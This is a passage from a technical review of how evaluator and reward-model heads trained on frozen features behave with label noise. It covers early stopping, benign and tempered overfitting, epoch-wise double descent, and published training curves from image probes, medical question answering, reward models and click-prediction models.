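The constants in this result are not explicit enough to predict the loss of accuracy on a particular dataset. The stopping rule is also hard to apply, because it ends training when the weight vector is four times as long as the ideal one, which the builder is still trying to find.

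Wu and colleagues simulated a case very close to the worked example, with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 features whose variances shrink as $1/i^2$. Only the 100 features with the largest variances affected the labels. The loss and the error rate on new cases were both close to their best possible values partway through training, then grew as the head began to fit every label. Wu and colleagues also proved that with suitable early stopping, the head's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, but if training runs to convergence, an error remains however large the dataset is. This matters when people read an evaluator's score as the probability that an answer is correct.

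Test accuracy does not always fall late in training, even with fixed features. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solved a model in which some labels follow a shared rule and the rest are random. In their model, test error rises late in training only if the features favour learning the shared rule strongly enough over fitting individual examples. The threshold depends on the share of random labels, not on the number of examples.

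Test accuracy can start to fall before memorisation is easy to see. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments with handwritten digits, it peaked between epochs 3 and 6. At epoch 5, the network still gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled training images when 20% of the labels were corrupted, and for 83% when 80% were corrupted. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and reached its halfway point between epochs 18 and 23. The first part of the decline may have had another cause, but anyone who waited for the network to reproduce wrong labels before ending training would have stopped too late.

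Models can also fit wrong answers faster than right ones early in training, which reverses the usual order. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this for models trained on arithmetic tasks with some wrong answers, when every step used the whole training set. It also reports a similar pattern in a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. The paper proposes that this happens because a wrongly labelled example can affect the gradient more than a correctly labelled one.

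The reversal also makes sense if the features contain no strong direction for the true rule at the start, as may be the case in arithmetic. The features given to evaluator heads often already carry information about correctness, so these heads seem more likely to learn the truth early. This is less certain when the backbone represents the property being detected weakly or in a complicated way.

This explanation applies to random label errors. If the errors instead follow a pattern, such as the consistent mistakes of a weaker model that supplied the labels, the pattern may also lie in a strong direction. The head can then learn that pattern as early as it learns the correct labels.

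### Heads with a hidden layer

Many evaluator heads, like the small Transformer in HSRM, are not linear. Their layers compute new features from the frozen ones, and these new features change during training, so the variances $\lambda_i$ of the last layer's inputs change too. The head can strengthen a useful direction that was weak in the backbone's features, but it can also lose it later.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of change by dividing a network into an encoder, which computes features, and a readout, the final linear layer. On tasks where a network fits its training data long before it does well on new cases, the readout adapted to the training examples first, while the encoder's features improved slowly and eventually allowed the network to generalise. With a linear head on a frozen backbone, only the readout can change,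 so better features cannot produce this late recovery. A head with hidden layers can still improve its own features, but only using the information the backbone provides.

Wrong labels can also harm networks with hidden layers. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small two-layer network with a trainable first layer. Each input combines a signal that shows the true class with random background noise. In the first stage of training, the network fits all the correctly labelled examples and predicts the true class of every mislabelled example. In the second stage, it uses the background noise to fit a fixed share of the wrong labels.

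Unlike the 2020 theorem, this analysis gives a minimum for the final test error. The minimum is half the probability that a label gets flipped, using the smaller probability if the two classes differ. With 20% of labels flipped in each class, the network would be wrong on at least 10% of test cases. However, the test cases reuse backgrounds from the training set with some fresh noise added, so the minimum applies to new cases that share incidental details with mislabelled training examples. For an evaluator, these might be solutions worded almost the same as a mislabelled one. The proof does not cover test cases with entirely new backgrounds.

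Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied how long the good stage lasts. They used approximate equations from statistical physics, which matched simulations well, to follow a network with $m$ hidden units and noisy numerical labels. The labels depend on a single direction in the inputs. With small initial weights in the second layer, training has three stages:

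- At times that do not grow with $m$, the network finds the useful direction, and training and test error fall together.
- At times much longer than this but much shorter than $m$, training error falls slowly and test error stays roughly the same.
- At times comparable to $m$ or longer, the network fits the noise, and test error rises.

By the end of the third stage, the network has lost the useful direction it learned in the first. Its test error then matches that of a method whose features never adapted to the data, so training for long enough can remove the whole advantage of a hidden layer.

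The analysis also implies that a wider network starts to overfit later, provided that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the width and time is measured on a particular scale. It does not show that widening the head delays overfitting when the dataset is fixed.

Networks do not always lose their features in this way. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) analyses infinitely wide two-layer networks where the first layer adapts quickly and the second slowly. The direction in which the second layer drifts determines whether the first layer keeps its learned features. A strong nonlinear component in the data makes feature loss more likely, while larger initial weights in the second layer make it less likely. The effect of larger weights complicates Advani and Saxe's advice to start with small weights, which was based on linear networks and simulations of nonlinear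 ones. For a head with hidden layers, the best initial scale may differ between layers.

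## When does fitting every label do no harm?

A head can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict almost every new case correctly. This can happen when the features have many more weak directions than there are training examples, because the head can then spread the effect of the wrong labels across those directions, where it barely changes predictions on new cases. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and it is the strongest argument against expecting accuracy to collapse late in training.

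### Spreading the noise thinly

The worked example in the previous section had 200 noisy ratings, one useful direction with variance 1 and 100 weak directions, so the head had too few weights to fit every rating. Suppose instead that there are $p$ weak directions, each with variance $\lambda$, where $p$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$. Many sets of weights now fit every rating exactly. Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, ends at the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

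Across thousands of weak directions, any two examples are almost at right angles. The head can therefore absorb the noise in one rating through tiny changes to many weights, with little effect on its other outputs. A new case is also almost at right angles to the training examples, so its score hardly changes either. If $a$ is the weight on the useful direction and $V$ is the variance that label noise adds to a new score, then roughly

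$$a=\frac{n}{n+p\lambda},\qquad V=\frac{\sigma^2 n}{p}.$$

Adding weak directions lowers $V$. But the head also uses these directions to fit the true part of the ratings, which takes weight away from the useful direction, so the total weak variance $p\lambda$ must stay small compared with $n$.

All four heads below fit all 200 ratings exactly, although 31% have the wrong sign. The figures use $p-n$ in place of $p$, which is more accurate when the two are close, and include some smaller errors. The squared error compares scores with the true ratings, and a head that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

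| Weak directions | Variance of each | Weight on useful direction | Typical noise in a score | Squared error | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 16 | 60% |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 91% |
| 20,000 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 99.99% |
| 200,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 90% |

The head can fit every rating with almost no loss of test accuracy when it has 20,000 very weak directions. With 250 weak directions, it has barely enough weights to fit the ratings, so it needs large ones, which ruin its test accuracy.

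In the last row, the weak directions absorb most of the signal. The squared error is nearly as bad as that of a head that always outputs zero, but the verdict is still right 90% of the time because the noise is small too. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that a perfect fit can classify new cases well while its squared error approaches that of a head that always outputs zero. It also shows that, with enough weak directions, the smallest perfect fit is the same as the maximum-margin separator. Gradient descent on a logistic loss moves towards that separator, so the argument also covers heads trained on yes-or-no labels.

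### The conditions on the features

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which feature spectra make a perfect fit harmless. Order the variances from largest to smallest, $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, and set aside the $k$ strongest directions. Two "effective ranks" describe the rest:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\bigl(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

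If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of directions. If one direction dominates, both are close to 1. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. Label noise then adds an error on new cases proportional to

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

A perfect fit is harmless if three ratios are small:

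- $r_0/n$, the total variance relative to the strongest direction, divided by the number of examples. If this is large, the weak directions may absorb the signal.
- $k^*/n$, the number of strong directions per example. The head cannot spread noise thinly along these.
- $n/R_{k^*}$, the number of examples per weak direction, where directions of very unequal variance count for less.

In the third row of the table, these ratios are about 0.1, 0.005 and 0.01. The first row fails on the third ratio, and the last row fails on the first ratio.

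The conditions are hard to meet when the spectrum is fixed and the number of examples keeps growing. Bartlett and colleagues found that variances proportional to $1/k^\alpha$ never meet them. With $\alpha=1$, an extra factor of $1/(\ln k)^\beta$ with $\beta>1$ makes the fit benign, but with any larger $\alpha$ it does not. The conditions are easier to meet with a finite number of features, if they far outnumber the examples and all have a small, even amount of variance.

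If the spectrum fails the test, the damage may still be limited. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, call overfitting "tempered" when, as the dataset grows, the error levels off above the best possible value instead of approaching it or growing without limit. For example, if 20% of training labels are wrong at random, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is wrong on about 20% of new cases however large the dataset is. For variances proportional to $1/k^\alpha$, a perfect fit eventually adds $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$ to the squared error, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, so the added error equals the noise variance when $\alpha=2$.

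*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) classifies overfitting for spectra with infinitely many directions by the limit of $k/r_k$ as $k$ grows. Overfitting is benign if the limit is zero, tempered if it is a positive constant and catastrophic if it is infinite. For variances of $1/k^\alpha$, the limit is $\alpha-1$, the same factor that Mallinar and colleagues found. If the variances shrink exponentially, $r_k$ stays bounded, so overfitting is catastrophic.

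Mallinar and colleagues also trained entire image networks until they fitted every label. Test error rose with the share of wrong training labels, and more data did not remove the effect. On handwritten digits, a network trained for one epoch approached the best possible accuracy as the training set grew, while an identical network trained to a perfect fit did not. Stopping earlier can therefore be better even where a perfect fit is tolerable.

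### Test error that falls twice

A rise in test error may also be temporary. In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. This can happen with a linear head on frozen features if part of the true signal lies in a feature direction so weak that the head learns it only after fitting much of the noise.

Take the same 200 ratings, with a noise variance of 4. The true rating now has two equally important parts. One lies along a direction with variance 1 and the other along a direction with variance 0.0001. Between them are 25 irrelevant directions with variance 0.01. Ignoring small errors in the two useful weights, the learning speeds from the previous section give a squared error on new cases of

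$$E(t)=e^{-2t}+0.5\bigl(1-e^{-0.01t}\bigr)^2+e^{-0.0002t}.$$

The first term is the strong part of the truth that the head has not yet learned, the second is fitted noise, and the third is the weak part of the truth. The error falls from 2.0 to 1.0 by $t=3$, rises to 1.4 around $t=400$, and falls to 0.5 by $t=30{,}000$.

At the earlier rate of 2 units of time per epoch, the error reaches its first minimum within two epochs, peaks at about epoch 200, and does not fall below that first minimum until after epoch 1,700. Few builders would train a head for that long, and the extra training would not help if the weakest direction held no signal.

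*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) reports that Stephenson and Lee produced the effect in much the same way, by adding noise only to the features that their model learns quickly. Their paper, *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), attributes the effect in linear regression to several falls and rises that occur at different times. Choosing a suitable learning rate for each feature makes these coincide and removes the second descent, sometimes with a lower final error.

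The rise and fall may have other causes in networks with more layers. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) looks for factors that a one-layer analysis would miss. In one example, Chou and colleagues traced the rise and fall to an unusual training recipe that made the network's features worse and left its final layer mismatched to them. Of these two problems, a linear head on a frozen backbone can only have the mismatch.

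Even when average accuracy recovers, the head may not get the same cases right as before. *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge* (Stern and Weinshall, 2024) measured the share of test cases that an image network gets right at some epoch but wrong at the end of training. In networks trained with wrong labels, when test accuracy rose again after falling, the gain came mostly from cases the network had never learned before, and many of the cases it had lost stayed lost. Networks trained with clean labels also forgot some cases while their overall accuracy kept rising, and the forgetting was worse in larger networks and with less data. If heads behave the same way, an evaluator with steady average accuracy could still be losing accuracy on one kind of answer.

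### What happens on frozen features with wrong labels

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that heads tolerate wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues trained linear heads on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labelled by people. In its noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong. With features from ResNet-50, an image network, the linear head scored 85.3% on correctly labelled test images. When they then fine-tuned the whole network on the same labels, accuracy was 71.9%. With correct training labels, fine-tuning did better, scoring 95.9% against the head's 90.2%.

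However, these heads did not fit every label. Zhu and colleagues penalised large weights and stopped training early, with a limit of 10 to 100 optimiser steps. They chose both settings by cross-validation, which tests each setting on parts of the training data held out in turn. The held-out labels contained the same kinds of errors as the rest, so the method needed no clean labels. There were also about 24 examples per feature, far too many for a linear head to reproduce arbitrary labels. The result shows that a well-tuned head can withstand many wrong labels, but it does not test benign overfitting.

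Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, explain why contrastive features make a linear head less prone to memorising label errors. Contrastive learning trains a network, without labels, to give similar features to altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. Xue and colleagues proved that if the images form compact, well-separated groups, the features vary strongly along one direction per group and very little along any other. The true labels lie mostly along the strong directions, so a linear head can learn them easily and has little room to memorise errors.

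Their proof also relies on a penalty on large weights. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the error bound contains a term proportional to

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sqrt\delta+\xi}{\beta},$$

where $\delta$ measures how loose the groups are and $\xi$ how much they overlap. Unless the groups are perfect, this term grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, so the guarantee does not extend to an unpenalised perfect fit. It also concerns the true labels of the training images, not new ones. And it is unclear whether correct and incorrect answers form such neat groups in the hidden states of a language model.

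Most of the accuracy lost to wrong labels can come from a poorly chosen weight penalty, which a small clean validation set can be enough to correct. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained linear heads on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using features from the network EfficientNet-B0. With a standard, mild weight penalty, accuracy was 88.8% with clean labels and 49.0% when 40% of the labels were wrong at random. They then set aside 1,000 correctly labelled images and used them to choose a better penalty. Accuracy with the noisy labels rose to 85.9%, although the head had only 4,000 images left to train on.

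The other experiment is less reassuring. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) used frozen features from DINOv2, a large image network, to sort photographs of skin lesions into eight classes. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. A linear head fell from 62.2% with clean labels to 40.9% with 40% random label errors. A head with a hidden layer fell from 68.4% to 45.4%, even though the training recipe included early stopping.

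A perfect training score can also be harmless because the labels are right. In *Training Neural Audio Classifiers with Few Data*, Pons, Serrà and Serra (2018) trained networks to recognise sounds using 1 to 100 examples per class. Their "prototypical networks" average the features of a few examples from each class and assign a new sound to the class with the nearest average. After these networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, their test accuracy stayed level. With 100 examples per class, it was 63% on city sounds and 68% on recordings of places. Pons and colleagues trained the features rather than freezing them. They added no label errors, so the networks had no deliberate noise to memorise.

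Class averages of frozen features should also resist random label errors for a separate reason. If two classes are equally common and a random share $r<1/2$ of labels is wrong, the expected difference between the class averages is multiplied by $1-2r$ but keeps its direction. With 40% of labels wrong, the difference is a fifth as long, but with enough examples the predictions stay the same. A linear head with zero initial weights takes its first gradient step in this same direction, so a classifier based on class averages resembles a linear head whose training stopped almost immediately.

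### What separates harmless from harmful cases

The experiments on frozen image features had similar error rates but very different results:

| Head | Examples per feature | Wrong labels | Accuracy with clean labels | Accuracy with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, ResNet-50, tuned | 24 | 40%, human | 90.2% | 85.3% |
| Wang and Zhang, ResNet-18, default penalty | 10 | 40%, random | 82.6% | 64.0% |
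| Wang and Zhang, EfficientNet-B0, default penalty | 4 | 40%, random | 88.8% | 49.0% |
| Li and Wang, DINOv2, linear head | 23 | 40%, random | 62.2% (balanced) | 40.9% (balanced) |

**Examples per feature.** The first three rows suggest that more examples per feature help, although the backbones and tuning also differ. But when a head is trained to convergence, adding examples can lower accuracy before raising it again. Suppose the noisy ratings from the start of this section come with 4,096 weak directions that have a total variance of 20. With 200 examples, a fully trained head is right about 97% of the time. With 2,000, it is right only 69% of the time, because it has much more noise to fit in the same number of directions. With 40,000, it can no longer fit every rating, and accuracy recovers to 93%. Evaluators with a few thousand labels and a few thousand features risk the drop in the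 middle of this range unless they use a penalty or early stopping.

In Wang and Zhang's EfficientNet features, the 40 strongest of 1,280 directions held 98.7% of the measured differences between class averages. When 40% of the labels were wrong, limiting the head to about the 60 strongest directions raised accuracy from 49.0% to 85.0%. Limiting it to random directions helped less. With clean labels, using every direction worked best, so the weaker directions did harm mainly because the head used them to fit wrong labels. An evaluator would benefit in the same way only if its backbone represents correctness along strong directions.

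Random errors leave the best possible verdict unchanged as long as the true label is the most common one for each kind of case. With ten equally likely classes, this holds until 90% of labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues' head on DINOv2 features scored 99.3% with clean labels, 95.5% with 80% random errors and 10.1% with 90%. Most evaluators choose between two verdicts, so their limit is 50%. Xue and colleagues' guarantee is stricter if the groups differ in size. With two classes and one group four times as large as another, it covers at most 20% wrong labels.

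Class imbalance probably explains much of the damage in Li and Wang's experiment. Their most common class has 54 times as many images as the rarest. If 40% of labels change at random, about nine in ten images with the rarest label belong to another class. An evaluator trained to detect rare events can have the same problem. If 2% of messages contain an attack and 10% of labels are wrong at random, about 84% of the messages labelled "attack" are harmless.

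Whether fitting every label does harm depends partly on whether the errors are random. Human errors in CIFAR-10N are not purely random, but they seem to rarely make a wrong label the most likely one. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the most likely human label is wrong for at most about 4% of images, even though 40% of individual labels are wrong. They also created errors that depended on each image's content. With 40% of labels wrong in this way, the DINOv2 head scored 93.4%, compared with 99.1% for random errors. With 50% wrong, it scored 74.7%, compared with 99.1% again for random errors. A head can still learn a rule that reproduces content-dependent errors, however many weak directions there are.

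## What do the training curves of real evaluators show?

Heads trained on frozen features seem to lose little accuracy after their peak in the few runs with published results for both the peak and a later epoch. Many studies publish only the best checkpoint or stop training soon after it, so we can't tell how much accuracy those heads would lose later. The sharpest recorded drops come from models in which every layer was trained. That evidence only partly applies to heads on frozen features, because the features in those models were also changing.

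### A medical study in which validation overstated the gains

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pavan Kumar Mantha, November 2026) describes in unusual detail the training of heads on three frozen language models, with 0.75, 3.7 and 8.2 billion parameters, to answer questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The language model turns the question and each option into separate vectors. One head converts the question's vector to 512 numbers, a second head does the same for each option, and the system picks the option whose converted vector is closest in direction to the question's.

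In the final version, the two heads together have 23.1 million weights for the smallest backbone, 94.4 million for the middle one and 60.8 million for the largest. They trained on 134,416 questions, so they have between 172 and 702 weights per question, which gives them ample capacity to memorise.

For each question, the loss trains the heads to score the correct answer above that question's wrong options and above the correct answers to other questions in the same batch of 4,096. The second comparison can create false labels because exam answers repeat. The training set has 65,649 distinct answers, and 64.5% of the questions share their answer with at least one other question. If the answer to two questions in a batch is "vitamin B12", the loss would penalise the heads for matching the first question with the second one's answer, although that answer is right. Mantha therefore masks repeated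 answers, leaving them out of the comparison. The mask only covers identical wording, so "heart attack" would still count as a wrong answer where the key has "myocardial infarction". Mantha reports no run without the mask, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

Training ended once validation loss had gone five epochs without improving, and Mantha kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest loss. Validation accuracy decided all the other settings. The first recipe used the backbone's last-layer vectors and a learning rate (the step size of gradient descent) of 0.001. Changing one setting at a time gave these validation accuracies:

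| Change to the first recipe | 3.7-billion backbone | 0.75-billion backbone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 45.3% | 43.7% |
| Dropout 0.3 | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Dropout 0.5 | 40.5% | 39.3% |
| Weight decay 0.05 | 39.5% | 40.3% |
| Hidden layers half as wide | 40.5% | 40.3% |
| Hidden layers twice as wide | 36.6% | 37.2% |

Dropout switches off a random share of a head's internal values at each training step, and weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Both are standard ways to reduce overfitting. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of less than about two points may be noise. Still, with both backbones, moderate dropout helped and a larger head hurt, as one would expect if the heads were overfitting.

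With better features, this pattern reversed. Mantha wrapped each text in a prompt that asks the backbone to sum it up, or answer it, in one word. With the 3.7-billion-parameter backbone, the prompt alone raised validation accuracy from 37.5% to 50.1%, more than any change to the head. Mantha then added hidden states from several layers and the lower learning rate. In this setting, doubling the width of the hidden layers raised accuracy by about two points. Dropout of 0.3 cut it from 55.3% to 50.0%, so a defence that works with one set of features can reduce accuracy with another.

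A lower learning rate may also help for reasons that have little to do with overfitting, since steps that are too large can prevent a head from learning at all. At the higher rate, heads that used only the backbone's middle layer stayed at chance accuracy, and their validation loss was lowest at epoch 2.

From the first recipe to the last, validation accuracy with the 3.7-billion-parameter backbone rose 18.6 points, about twice the 9.4-point rise in test accuracy. With the smallest backbone, the gains were 15.3 and 8.7 points. Test accuracy never fell in this comparison, but validation accuracy became a worse estimate of it. With the larger backbone, validation accuracy was 4 points above test accuracy under the first recipe and 14 points above it under the last.

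The largest backbone's heads scored 57.3% on the validation set but 46% on the test set. Mantha points to two differences between the sets: validation questions share answers with the training set, and the mix of subjects is different. Dental questions make up 29% of the test set but only 4% of the validation set, and these heads got 37.6% of them right, compared with about 49.5% of the other questions. If the test set had as few dental questions as the validation set, the heads would have scored about 49%, so the mix of subjects explains only about 3 of the 11 points. Choosing the best of several dozen runs on the same 4,000 validation questions might explain another point or two. Repeated answers could plausibly explain much of the rest.

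The heads did learn something about how questions relate to their answer options. When Mantha paired validation questions with the options of other questions, accuracy fell to about 24%, close to chance. The final heads also scored 41.7% to 46.0% on the test set, well above the 28.1% from always choosing the option that was most often correct in training. But Mantha does not report accuracy by epoch, so we can't tell whether longer training would have made these heads worse.

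### Twelve image heads that peaked early

*Efficient Probing heads*, a public collection published by billpsomas, has more information about timing. It contains one head for each of 37 frozen image models, or backbones. The backbone produces a vector for every small patch of an image. The head learns which patches to give the most weight, combines their vectors into one, and uses the result to sort the image into one of 1,000 classes. Combining the vectors this way is called attention pooling. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version these heads use.

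The training schedule was 90 epochs on ImageNet-1k, a set of 1.28 million photographs. At first, the training code kept only the latest checkpoint. Twelve of the heads had peaked so early that billpsomas trained them again to save the best epoch. Counting from epoch 0, seven peaked at epoch 6 and the other five between epochs 11 and 15. Their peak accuracies ranged from 77.85% to 88.36%.

The table accompanying the heads omits the final accuracy of these twelve, so it does not show how far their accuracy fell. The other 25 heads come from the last epoch of their runs, and 13 of them have a counterpart in the 2025 paper. Those 13 score between 0.1 points higher and 1.2 points lower than the paper's figures. This is only a rough check on late checkpoints, because the runs differ and none of the 13 peaked early.

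*Attention, Please!* (2026) picks the peak by accuracy on the ImageNet validation set and reports that same accuracy, according to its project page. Choosing and measuring on the same images makes the peak look slightly too high and would exaggerate any later fall. The effect should be small here because, with 50,000 validation images, chance moves an accuracy of 87% by only about 0.15 points. Picking the best of 90 epochs might therefore add a few tenths of a point.

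Memorisation may not be why these heads peaked early. With mid-sized backbones, a head has about 2.1 million parameters, fewer than two per training image. Psomas and colleagues also crop and flip the images at random, which makes memorisation harder because each image's features change from one epoch to the next. They raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten epochs. If the reruns kept this schedule, seven heads peaked while the learning rate was still rising, and the decline may have happened because the steps had become too large.

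How early a head's accuracy peaked also depended on its backbone. Most of the heads that peaked early used backbones trained to match images with text, and the rest used backbones whose training also favoured a good overall description of the image. By contrast, the backbone MAE was trained to fill in missing patches, and a head on one version of it rose from 60.0% accuracy after 10 epochs to 75.6% after 90. This fits the theory that heads learn strong directions first, because a head has little left to gain after a few epochs if its backbone already separates the classes along strong directions.

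### Correctness heads that stopped too soon

Ending training at the accuracy peak can also produce a worse evaluator. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained small heads to predict whether a frozen image classifier had given the right answer. Some heads used only the classifier's confidence, while others also used "routing" data, which describe how the classifier processed the image internally.

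In one experiment, Liang and colleagues replaced the real verdicts with random draws whose probabilities depended only on the classifier's confidence, so they knew the best possible predictions and knew that routing data could not improve them. They trained every head for 100 epochs and kept two checkpoints from each run, one with the highest validation accuracy and one with the lowest validation loss.

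For heads that used only confidence, selecting the checkpoint by accuracy gave epoch 18 on average, and selecting it by loss gave epoch 56. On new cases, the earlier checkpoints had a loss 0.0264 above the best possible value, compared with 0.0007 for the later ones. The heads' probabilities kept improving long after their accuracy had levelled off. These heads had a hidden layer of 64 units but only one informative input, so they could hardly tell individual examples apart. This probably kept them from memorising the examples.

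Heads with routing data reached their accuracy peak later, at epoch 37 on average, and so had more time to improve their probabilities. As a result, routing data that were useless by design falsely appeared to help in 50 of 120 tests at the checkpoints with the best accuracy, but in none at the checkpoints with the lowest loss. Soudry and colleagues' advice to watch the error rate and ignore the loss therefore suits a head used only for verdicts, but the loss is the better guide if people will use the head's scores as probabilities.

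### What changes when the backbone trains too

*Comparison of Image Processing Models in Quark Gluon Jet Classification* (2026) trained image models to identify which kind of particle had produced a spray of debris in a collider. Validation AUC (another name for AUROC) tended to peak earlier, before declining, when more of the backbone was trained. A larger dataset raised the peak but did not prevent the decline. A head on frozen features will therefore probably peak later than curves from whole-model training suggest.

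This matters for the best-known curves of reward models, which come from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Its reward models learn from pairs of chatbot responses in which a person has marked the better one. Wang and colleagues added a linear layer to Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and trained the whole network. They used about 170,000 pairs and held back 10% for validation.

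A graph by Wang and colleagues shows performance on the training and validation sets rising together during the first epoch. In later epochs, performance kept rising on the training set but declined somewhat on the validation set. They give no figures for the decline. Around the end of each epoch, the scores of both preferred and rejected responses also jumped while the difference between them hardly changed, so higher scores alone don't indicate progress.

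Wang and colleagues then tracked several training methods on three validation sets, one with the original human labels, one with labels from the language model GPT-4, and one with only the pairs on which the two agreed. With standard training, accuracy on the original labels peaked at around 4,500 steps, which at 32 pairs per step is close to the end of the first epoch, and then fell. Standard training still scored higher on the original labels than methods that corrected or softened suspicious training labels, but its accuracy fluctuated much more on the other two sets. Wang and colleagues concluded that standard training was fitting errors in the labels. If they are right, some of those errors followed a pattern, because fitting purely random errors could not have given standard training an advantage on unseen labels.

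Overfitting can occur without mislabelled pairs. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the 10% of pairs with the clearest preferences, training loss quickly approached zero and validation loss rose. They think the model had learned superficial differences between the responses. For their main experiments, they trained reward models for a single epoch. Iterative data smoothing, which softens the labels as training progresses, is meant to address the same decline in performance after the first epoch.

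A true collapse occurs in models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that test AUC rose throughout the first epoch and dropped sharply at the start of the second, a pattern it calls the one-epoch phenomenon. This happened in the model behind Alibaba's advertising platform, in a much simpler network and on two public datasets.

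These models learn a separate vector, called an embedding, for every user attribute and product. The simplified Alibaba dataset has about 10 million examples but 22 million different identifiers, and an advertised product appears only 11 times on average. During the first epoch, training adjusts each embedding to fit the labels of the examples it appears in. When the same examples return in the second epoch, their embeddings contain much information about whether the user clicked.

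Zhang and colleagues measured this by training a simple classifier to tell clicks from non-clicks using the embeddings alone. They defined the separation between the two groups as $2(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the classifier's error rate, so separation is 0 for guessing and 2 for a perfect classifier. At the start of the second epoch, separation jumped on the training examples but stayed level on the test examples. The network's upper layers quickly adapted to the embeddings of examples they had already been trained on, and so got worse on new ones.

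Zhang and colleagues also froze part of the network after the first epoch. Test AUC still collapsed when only the upper layers continued to train, and collapsed less when only the embeddings did. The first case resembles training an evaluator head on frozen features, except that the embeddings had already been fitted to the same examples and labels. A backbone has normally never trained on the labels used for its head. A similar risk could arise if the backbone was trained on the problems from which the head later learns, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Its hidden states might then reveal correctness more clearly for those problems than for new ones.

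Dropout, weight decay, and shrinking each embedding to a single number did not help the advertising models. Leaving out the product identifiers prevented the collapse but produced a worse model than training for one epoch with all the data. A logistic regression, which has no upper layers, overfitted only slightly.

Memorisation can be harmless even when the whole model is trained. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on long worked solutions. After 16 epochs the model had memorised its training data almost perfectly and validation loss had risen substantially, yet repeating a small dataset worked better than using more data for fewer epochs. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) trained a smaller model for 64 epochs on a fixed set of text. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions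 kept improving after validation loss began to rise, because the right options kept becoming more likely relative to the wrong ones. Both papers trained models to write text, and memorisation may harm writing less than it harms judging.

### How large are the falls?

The table compares the runs for which a peak is known, including three from earlier sections.

| Model | Backbone | Measure | Early in training | Later |
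|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-beam head | Frozen | Accuracy | 69.13% (epoch 1) | 67.14% (epoch 30) |
| Prompt-injection head on Kimi-K3 | Frozen | AUROC | 0.974 (epoch 1) | 0.953 (epoch 10) |
| Last layer of a cat-and-dog classifier | Frozen | Accuracy | 91% | 90.75% (epoch 500) |
| Twelve attention-pooling heads | Frozen | Accuracy | 77.85% to 88.36% (epochs 6 to 15) | Not in the published table |
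| Reward model of Wang and colleagues | Trained | Accuracy | Peak near the end of epoch 1 | Some decline (graph only) |
| Click models of Zhang and colleagues | Trained | AUC | Peak at the end of epoch 1 | Sharp fall in epoch 2 (graph only) |

None of the three frozen-backbone heads with complete figures collapsed. Only the click models collapsed suddenly, and their embeddings had already adapted to the training labels. But a small drop can still matter when an evaluator is otherwise very accurate. On Kimi-K3, the drop in AUROC means the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 2.6% to 4.7%.

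Wrong labels lowered accuracy far more than this in Wang and Zhang's experiment with EfficientNet features, but that experiment compared a head trained on clean labels with one trained on noisy labels. It does not show the second head's accuracy earlier in training, so we can't tell whether that accuracy fell as training continued.

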